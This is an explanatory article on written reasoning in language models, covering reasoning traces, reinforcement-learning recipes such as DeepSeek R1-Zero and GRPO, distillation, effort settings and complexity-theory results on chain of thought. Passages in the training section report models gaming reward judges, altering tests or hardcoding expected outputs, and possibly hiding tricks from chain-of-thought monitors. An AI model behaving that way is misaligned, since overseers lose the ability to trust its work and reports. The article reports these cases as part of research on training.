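# Written reasoning in language models: what it adds to performance and whether it resembles human thinking

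## What written reasoning is and how it entered current models

Written reasoning is text that a language model produces between receiving a question and giving its answer. It tends to look like a person's rough working: the model restates the problem, tries a calculation, finds a mistake and starts over. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and the chain of thought for one particular question a reasoning trace. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training through reward), to write a trace before it answers. The leading commercial models are now all reasoning models, and a trace often runs to thousands of words that the user never sees.

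In technical use, calling a language model a "reasoning model" means only that it writes an intermediate response that goes through the task step by step. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares the term with "neural network". An artificial neural network does not literally work like a brain, and the name "reasoning model" is likewise not evidence that the model reasons as people do.

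### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, the network processes all the text so far in a single run from its first layer to its last. This run, called a forward pass, ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software around the network picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. The network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether it yields the word "the" or the answer to a hard sum.

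A later pass can look up intermediate results that the network computed at earlier tokens. But within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the last layer's results can reach the first layer only through the output token. Once the model has written down a number, it can use that number starting from the first layer.

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, hands out 96 pencils and shares the rest equally among 4 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get?

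A direct answer is an answer without intermediate text, so the figures 168 and 72 never appear. Here it is "18", which is probably a single token. The model has to get from the question to 18 in one forward pass through its layers, either by computing a product, a difference and a quotient or by some shortcut that gives the same number.

With a chain of thought, the model might write: "14 boxes of 12 pencils make 168 pencils. 168 − 96 = 72. 72 ÷ 4 = 18. Each classroom gets 18 pencils." That is roughly forty tokens, each produced by its own forward pass. When the model writes 72, both 168 and 96 are already in its input, and only one subtraction remains. Later steps also build on earlier mistakes. If the model had written 158 instead of 168, it would most likely have gone on to get 62 and then 15.5 pencils per classroom.

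A current flagship model would get this problem right without writing anything down. Writing out the steps starts to matter when a problem has dozens or hundreds of them. This account covers only what a model's design permits, and experiments are needed to show whether trained models use their text this way.

### One network writes the trace and the answer

These systems use a single network to write the reasoning trace and the answer. The network writes the trace token by token, then writes the answer the same way, with the trace in its input. Some descriptions refer to a reasoning "layer" or "overlay" on top of a language model, which is misleading if it suggests that a separate module does the thinking and passes its conclusion to another module that writes the answer.

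In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) describes how written reasoning works in GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model's reply contains special tokens that label one stretch of text "analysis" and another "final", but both stretches contain the same kind of text. A parser, a small program outside the network, detects the labels and sends the analysis to a separate stream.

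Switching reasoning off happens at the same level. DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, begins the reply with the token that marks the end of thinking, so the model continues as if its reasoning were already complete. The whole network still runs. Ronacher adds that some older models, with thinking disabled, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it to a destination that discards whatever it receives.

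Outsiders have to infer more about closed models, but the way OpenAI counts reasoning tokens is consistent with reasoning being generated text like any other output. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these tokens take up room in the same context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) as everything else, and OpenAI bills them as output.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the separate code around a model that builds prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of state. Commercial products add a parser and often a summariser, but neither these nor the harness writes the trace.

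### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021, researchers had to teach a model to write out its working for each task. In *Show Your Work*, Maxwell Nye and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". The tasks were mechanical: adding long numbers digit by digit, evaluating polynomials, and tracing short computer programs line by line. Models trained to use the scratchpad got 50.7% of the polynomials right, compared with 31.8% for models trained to give the result directly.

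Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a larger effect without any training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of working and the answer, and let the model continue in the same style. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems like the one about the pencils. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when the examples showed only questions and answers, and 56.9% when the examples also showed the working. Smaller models gained little or nothing, and often wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

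Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write, and then asked for the final answer in a second prompt. The accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. No one had trained that model specially for the phrase, which matters to the later argument about where the ability comes from.

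For the next two years, users mostly elicited written reasoning by prompting for it, though chat models also began to show their working on mathematics without a special request. OpenAI changed the practice in September 2024 with a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote out steps on such problems, so these scores don't compare reasoning with no reasoning. o1 differed in that it wrote far more steps and its training targeted them.

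OpenAI also chose to show users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw trace. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, let users read the traces in full and published the training recipe. According to Raschka, the reward depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on the content of the trace. Much of what researchers have since learned about traces comes from R1 and other open models, because anyone can read and alter their traces.

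A model that always writes a long trace is slow and expensive on easy questions, so companies soon made the reasoning optional. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that let users choose between an immediate answer and "extended thinking". The same month OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its last model without a chain of thought. According to Google Cloud's documentation, developers could give Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of up to 24,576 tokens, or set it to zero to turn thinking off. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, used software to choose between a quick model and a reasoning model based on the difficulty of the request.

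Named levels of reasoning effort have since replaced token budgets. This setting changes how much reasoning text a model tends to write, though the length still varies with the question at any level. Raschka notes that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings. The levels have also reached ordinary users. In October, low, medium and high replaced a single "Extended Thinking" option in Google's Gemini app, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

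Developers can set a hard limit on length separately from effort. *Gemini thinking*, a guide to Google's programming interface, describes the maximum output length as a cutoff that doesn't change how much thinking the model allocates. A model that reaches the cutoff in the middle of its trace stops there. The developer may get an empty answer and still pays for the thinking tokens.

Token use can vary widely between effort levels. The programmer Willison (2026) has new models draw a pelican riding a bicycle in vector-graphics code. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at the next level up and 88.71 cents at the maximum. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, that is about 2,900 tokens at high effort and 22,000 at the maximum, including the code for the picture. The comparison uses one prompt and one drawing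 per level, so the ratio may not be typical.

### The newest models and the missing off switch

The recent flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely no longer offer a choice between reasoning and a direct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects, and Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) introduces Carbon as its strongest. Anthropic's most capable generally available model is Claude Fable 5.2.

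According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in both models, and requests that try to disable it or set a token budget in the old manner return an error. Developers can instead adjust effort, which has five levels and defaults to "high". Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, also doesn't allow thinking to be disabled. But *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, lists the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as models that accept the "disabled" setting.

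According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the effort level "none", and developers should use "low" instead. OpenAI's smaller models still accept "none". The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, so the claim that reasoning cannot be turned off in that model is an extrapolation from its predecessor.

Google similarly lists low, medium and high thinking levels for Gemini 4 Argon, with medium as the default and nothing below low. The list does not include the newer Carbon, but Real Python's programming tutorial *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes it as Argon with more thinking and the same adjustable level. Carbon therefore probably has no off setting either. Google Cloud had already ruled out turning thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

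| Developer | Models that allow reasoning to be off | Models with no off setting | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | AWS; Anthropic |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | Google Cloud; Google |

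When thinking is "always on", users can no longer turn it off, but the length of the trace still varies. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude determines for each request whether to think and how much, so an easy question may get no trace at all.

Researchers can measure what a trace adds by removing it and seeing how much worse the model does, but the usual ways of removing it mostly no longer work on Claude Fable 5.2. Evaluators used to write the first words of the model's answer so that it had no room for working, but Anthropic's interface now rejects this. They could also ask for an immediate answer. Anthropic found that this instruction usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking, but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Outside researchers who want a clean comparison must therefore use older, smaller or open models.

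### What users see in place of the trace

OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, but it charges for them. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning. In OpenAI's example, a question about the capital of France produces a four-sentence summary and a one-sentence answer. OpenAI says a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together.

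Google returns only the final output by default and offers "thought summaries" as an option. It too charges for the full thoughts, although it sends only the summary. Each reply also includes a "signature", an encrypted version of the model's reasoning state, which the developer cannot read but must send back for the conversation to continue with its earlier reasoning intact. Google also counts as thoughts any images a Gemini model produces along the way, and these may have no text summary. In a special background mode, Gemini 4 can generate up to about a million tokens of thinking and answer combined, minus the length of the input.

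Anthropic was more open at first. It showed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in full, then started to condense the longer ones with its next generation of models in May 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 returns "thinking blocks" that developers must pass back unchanged, even when they are empty, and that work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. Anthropic's guide also lists "reasoning extraction" among the reasons the system declines a request. Ronacher mentions a paper from the summer of 2026 that showed how to get traces out of closed models.

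A summary of a reasoning trace may leave out false starts, and readers can't use it to check whether a particular sentence in the trace affected the answer. Most experiments that cut, corrupt or replace parts of a trace therefore use open models, and researchers can only infer that the results also apply to the leading closed models.

Researchers agree on most of this history but disagree about what the written reasoning does. Some hold that writing out steps lets a model do computation that it could not do in a single forward pass, while others hold that reasoning training mainly brings out ability the model already had. They also disagree about whether the content of a trace matters or mainly its length, whether a trace accurately describes what the model computed, and whether any of this counts as thinking in the human sense.

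## How models are trained to reason in text and how its length is set

A language model first learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, after which it can already write out some reasoning steps. The long reasoning traces of current models come from later training. The best-documented method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give the model questions whose answers a program can check, have it attempt each question several times, and adjust its weights so that successful attempts become more likely. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in detail. OpenAI publishes less, but according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it trained these two open models with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models.

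### One training step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. Developers usually have such a model imitate worked examples first, but DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 responses to each. The prompt included an instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the 16 responses to a question differed and could include both right and wrong answers.

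A program then scored the responses. For mathematics, the model had to write its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and the program compared it with the known answer. For programming, the program ran the code on test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct solution earned 1 and any other earned 0. A second reward of equal weight depended on whether the response used the tags properly.

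The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same question. The result is the response's advantage:

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a small model writes eight responses to the problem about the 14 boxes of pencils, and two of them end with the correct answer, 18. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight responses use the tags properly, the format reward doesn't change the advantages, because it raises every reward and the mean by the same amount.

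Finally, the algorithm changes the network's weights so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and those of responses with a negative advantage become less probable. Two terms in the training objective keep the change small. One limits how much a single update can improve the objective by shifting a response's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The next training step then starts with new questions.

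The formula also determines which questions are useful for training. If only one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Developers therefore choose questions that their model sometimes solves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, dropping those where almost all attempts failed or almost all succeeded. Reflection also treated a task as flawed if the model could answer it correctly without a chain of thought.

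Alibaba's Qwen team used far fewer questions, 3,995, in the reasoning stage of training its Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. Unlike R1-Zero, that model had already learned from long worked traces before this stage.

### The trace's content earned no reward

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the text between the reasoning tags, so a trace with a false statement, a digression or two mistakes that canceled out received the same advantage as a flawless trace with the same answer. The reward also did not favor traces that accurately described the model's computation.

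The update still changes the trace, because each response has a single advantage that applies to all of its tokens. A correct answer therefore makes the reasoning before it more probable, including any useless parts. Over many samples, steps that often lead to correct answers should gain more probability than steps that only sometimes accompany them. But a harmless habit can persist because the reward doesn't penalize it.

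DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, using a second model to judge them, but gave up. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to get higher scores from the judge without reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek also tried tree search, the technique used in the game-playing program AlphaGo, without success, because there are far more ways to continue a text than a game of chess.

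Reflection kept a similar separation in 2026, on tasks where cheating is easier. A model repairing a program can alter the tests or write the expected outputs directly into the code, so Reflection had another model inspect solutions that passed their tests, and cancelled the reward for correctness when it found cheating. For software tasks, this judge received only the final code change. Reflection also monitored the chain of thought for signs of an intention to cheat, but did not train against those signs. A model that loses reward for mentioning a trick in its trace might stop mentioning the trick but keep using it.

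### What R1-Zero's training produced

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward had no term for length. This is probably because longer attempts at hard questions were correct more often, so they more often had positive advantages.

DeepSeek's training settings also contributed to the growth, although DeepSeek attributes it entirely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer and can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably kept some of the longest attempts from succeeding.

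R1-Zero also began to go back over its work, check results and try other approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words that tend to accompany this behavior, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Longer responses would contain more of these words anyway, so the counts are weak evidence of how much actual checking increased.

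In one trace from the middle of training, the model interrupts its work on an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and then starts the derivation again. DeepSeek presented this as a striking case of a model learning to rethink. *Nature* later published the work, and according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like after reviewers' comments.

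Reinforcement learning can lengthen a trace without adding much calculation, so a longer trace isn't necessarily more useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model on one problem at a time and tracking its internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular kinds of text. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for operations such as expanding, substituting and simplifying. Very hard problems made the responses longer, but the features they strengthened had more to do with filler and connecting phrases. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, however, and R1-Zero was trained on many problems of varying difficulty.

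R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read. They sometimes mixed English and Chinese, probably because DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained mostly on text in those two languages. Training did not penalize switching languages if the answer was correct.

The method didn't work on every base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and these models started to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, and its training data already included a good deal of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether the training creates new ability or brings out ability the base model already had.

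### From R1-Zero to R1

To make a model people could use, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the tokens of chosen example responses. The table shows the model's results at these stages. ArenaHard tests answers to open-ended requests, with another AI model as the judge, so it is closer to what ordinary users want than AIME is.

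| Version | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable, conversational traces | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a reward for consistent language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on a mix of reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
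| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 92.3 |

Training the model to imitate readable traces lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points, and the next round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The examples for Dev3 came largely from the model itself. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Dev2 model generated candidate responses and DeepSeek kept the best.

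Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was trained with two rewards that depended on the trace. The first, a language reward, was the proportion of words in the trace in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, it kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The second, used in the last stage of training, came from a safety model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Neither reward measured whether the reasoning was correct or matched the model's internal computation.

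No program can check answers to general requests, so DeepSeek scored them with a model of human preferences. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the scoring.

Training R1-Zero and R1 cost little by industry standards. DeepSeek estimated that the two together took about $294,000 in rented computing time, not counting the cost of the base model. Later runs are much bigger. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses, while Reflection's Beam produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Many of Beam's attempts were long programming or web search sessions that alternated between reasoning and using tools, and the median attempt took about 12 minutes.

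### Distillation

Most small reasoning models learn through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

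DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a model of the same size. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. The distilled version solved 72.6%, and also did better on science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming (57.2% against 40.2%). The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, a model about twenty times larger. Distillation passes on an ability with little compute, but only once a stronger model has it.

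A distilled student learns to reproduce its teacher's traces token by token, so it writes "wait" because the teacher did, whether or not the word leads to useful checking in its own case. R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, wrote "wait" more often because responses containing it tended to succeed. Research on traces often uses distilled models, and this difference affects how far its findings, including those about how closely traces resemble human thinking, apply to models that learned by reinforcement.

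A student fine-tuned on finished traces practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes that the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response. At each position, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives the student a target at every position, whereas GRPO gives it only one score for the whole response. In the Qwen team's early experiments, distilling small models from a teacher's probabilities gave better results than the full four-stage training, with about a tenth of the computing time.

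DeepSeek now also uses on-policy distillation to combine models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained one student on the guidance of more than ten of them. The student minimises

*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ · *D*(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where *D* measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of teacher *i*, and the weight *w*ᵢ reflects that teacher's importance. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), had more than 40 teachers.

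### Training a model to adjust its length

R1 had no effort setting, but the length of its traces varied with the question. It used fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simpler problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a model to respond to an effort setting as well, its input must include a signal for the setting, and its training must connect that signal to shorter or longer traces.

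The simplest training method is imitation. To let users turn Qwen3's thinking on or off, the Qwen team fine-tuned a reasoning model on a mixture of responses with full traces and responses with an empty thinking block. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software turns thinking off by starting the reply with an empty block, much as DwarfStar does for DeepSeek's models. *K2-V2* (2025) extends imitation to three levels of effort. Its developers had OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, write training examples for low, medium and high effort, and marked each level with its own special token. The lengths were fairly uniform at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort.

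Developers set the reasoning level of OpenAI's open models by writing, for example, "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. OpenAI trained the models to support three levels, but the model card does not explain what reward or examples OpenAI used.

DeepSeek has published a fuller recipe for V4.1-Flash. The system prompt contains an effort number from 1 to 100. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question at each of several effort levels, and the algorithm compares a response only with others at the same level. A short response at low effort therefore doesn't compete with a long one at high effort. The reward also includes a deduction for length:

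length reward = −min{*C*, *k*(*b*) · *ℓ* / *L*}, with *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ · exp(−(*b* − *b*ₘᵢₙ) / *τ*)

Here *b* is the effort number, *ℓ* is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is a reference length, and *C* is the largest possible deduction. The deduction per token, *k*(*b*), falls exponentially as effort rises, at a rate that depends on *τ*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 more tokens of checking would raise the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the checking adds 0.05 to the average reward. If the penalty for those tokens is 0.10 at effort 50, it outweighs the gain, and training favours the shorter response. With *τ* = 25, the penalty for the same tokens is about 0.014 at effort 100, and training favours the longer one. The model can learn which checks add more reward than they lose to the penalty at each effort level,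 and this varies by question.

DeepSeek trained on a limited set of effort numbers, but values in between produce intermediate lengths. The public service offers three settings, low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100. Raising the effort number from 25 to 100 makes the output about two and a half times as long and improves accuracy, though with diminishing returns.

DeepSeek created the three modes of the earlier DeepSeek-V4 differently. It trained separate specialists with different length penalties and limits on text length, then merged them through distillation. The top mode also adds a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model to reason exhaustively, so some of its extra length may come from that instruction.

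For Beam, the effort setting determined a token budget during training. An attempt that used up its budget ended there and earned no reward for correctness, and a small penalty per token favoured the shorter of two correct solutions. With these rules, the typical length of Beam's responses was roughly stable as long as the mix of tasks stayed the same, and it varied by less than 5% in the second half of training. The steady growth in length seen in R1-Zero is therefore not an inevitable result of rewarding correct answers.

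A length penalty that applies regardless of output quality can eliminate the trace altogether. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates queries after a short chain of thought, with a median of 52 tokens. When the developers added such a penalty, the median at first fell to 6 tokens while quality rose. Further training led the model to omit the trace, which was an easy way to avoid the penalty. The share of responses with any written reasoning dropped from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality ended slightly below where it had started.

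*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduced this kind of pressure by linking the length penalty to difficulty, so that correct responses to questions the model rarely solves lose little for being long. In *e1* (2025), a model trained to follow an effort value in its prompt matched its starting model's accuracy with about a third of the tokens and still wrote more on harder problems.

### Why a token limit is not an effort setting

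A hard token limit only cuts a reply off, so it doesn't affect traces that would have ended before reaching it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write programs for robots with a thinking limit of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. Median thinking per turn was 420 tokens with the higher limit and 387 with the lower one. Because the model seldom came near either limit, the study treated the two settings as repeated runs of the same model.

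Much tighter limits do cut responses off. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) reran several models with a maximum of 1,024 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. Between 78% and 100% of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished, depending on the model and test, and unfinished responses counted as wrong. A low score under such a limit doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had kept its reasoning short from the start.

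Users can set a limit on the length of Qwen3's thinking. When the thinking reaches that limit, the software stops it, inserts an instruction to give the solution now because time is short, and closes the thinking block. The model then answers from whatever it has written so far. The Qwen team did not train it on interrupted traces, and believes it can answer from them because it learned to answer with both full and empty traces.

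## The view that written steps carry out computation

One explanation for why R1-Zero's traces grew longer during training is that the extra tokens let the model do computation that would not fit into a single forward pass. On this view, the text is part of the computation, much as carried digits are part of long multiplication on paper.

The argument starts from the fixed number of layers in a network, say 60. Each layer can do a huge number of operations in parallel, but an operation that needs another's result must happen in a later layer. One forward pass therefore allows about 60 rounds of operations that build on each other. Because each written token returns a result to the first layer, a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 60,000 rounds in sequence.

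### Five cups and a series of swaps

Five cups in a row hide five objects, A to E. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then makes five more swaps. Which object ends up in position 2?

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 and 5 | B D E A C |
| 1 and 4 | A D E B C |
| 2 and 3 | A E D B C |
| 4 and 5 | A E D C B |

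The answer is E. A model that writes down each row needs only the previous row and one swap to produce the next, and the work per row does not grow with the number of swaps.

A model that answers directly has to get from the list of swaps to "E" in one pass. Following the swaps in order would take one round of operations per swap. Combining neighbors is faster. The first two swaps amount to a single rearrangement, as do the middle two and the last two, and a layer can work out all three at the same time. Six swaps then take three rounds, a thousand take 10, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same. Mathematicians know of methods for four cups or fewer that take a fixed number of rounds however many swaps there are, but they know of none for five cups.

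Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on a similar task that used arbitrary rearrangements of five objects instead of swaps. Networks that answered directly mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing at random among the five objects. Networks that wrote out the arrangement after each step solved the task.

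Li and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the extra information about the task that written steps provide during training, rather than from depth. They trained another set of networks to predict the same intermediate arrangements but did not feed the predictions back in as input. These networks still could not solve the task well, so the improvement depended on reading earlier results back in. Shallow networks trained the same way as this second set did well at moderate lengths on a problem that parallel methods handle easily, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7.

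### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much computation they need as the input gets longer. To apply it to language models, theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine a few bits into one. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³, and the gates may include majority votes over many bits. In the class NC¹, the gates have only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of *n*, as it does when combining neighboring swaps. The five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Theorists widely believe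 that no such method exists (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), and several of the theorems below assume this.

Without a chain of thought, transformers seem confined to TC⁰. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) found that essentially all known results put them there.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this limit to school mathematics. They studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using remainders modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. Their impossibility theorem assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ and that the network stores each internal number with about log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the problem. For any fixed depth, and any width that grows polynomially with *n*, there is a length at which no setting of the weights gives the right answer to every expression. The network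 fails because the arithmetic can't all be done at once, even though a wide network can do a lot of arithmetic in total.

The same paper proves that a small network can solve these problems if it writes out the steps. For arithmetic, five layers with five attention heads each can produce a derivation that carries out one operation per line, and the network doesn't have to be wider for longer expressions. For linear equations, four layers are enough. Feng and colleagues explain the difference through "effective depth", which grows with the length of the written derivation because each output returns to the input. They also trained transformers on both tasks, on finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and on counting the edits needed to turn one string into another. Networks trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Those trained on worked solutions learned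 the tasks and could handle inputs longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. At each step, the transformer looks up the two values that the next gate needs, computes that gate's output and writes it down. Later steps can then read that output as input, however deep in the circuit the gate is. The theorem assumes that numbers inside the network have a fixed precision and that the network's width grows with the logarithm of the input length. It also allows a different network for each input length, which is lenient because a real model has to handle all lengths with one set of weights.

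Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, pinned down how much each amount of text adds. They compared a transformer with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. In their construction, each written token stands for one step of the machine and records the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what is on the current cell, the network adds up all the recorded moves, which gives the machine's position, and then looks up what the machine last wrote there. The written text serves as the machine's memory. In the other direction, an ordinary algorithm can simulate the transformer at a moderate cost. Together:

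TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²), up to logarithmic factors on the right

Here TIME(*t*) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set a transformer can solve by writing about *t* tokens before it answers. If *t* can be any polynomial in *n*, both ends of the formula become P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so a transformer that can write polynomially many tokens solves exactly the problems in P.

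| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Taking a majority vote |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need very little memory | No known reasoning problem where this helps |
| About *n* | Any problem for a machine with a fixed set of states | Tracking five cups |
| About *n*² | Also some searches through networks | Whether one-way streets lead from one place to another |
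| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P | Working out the output of any given circuit |

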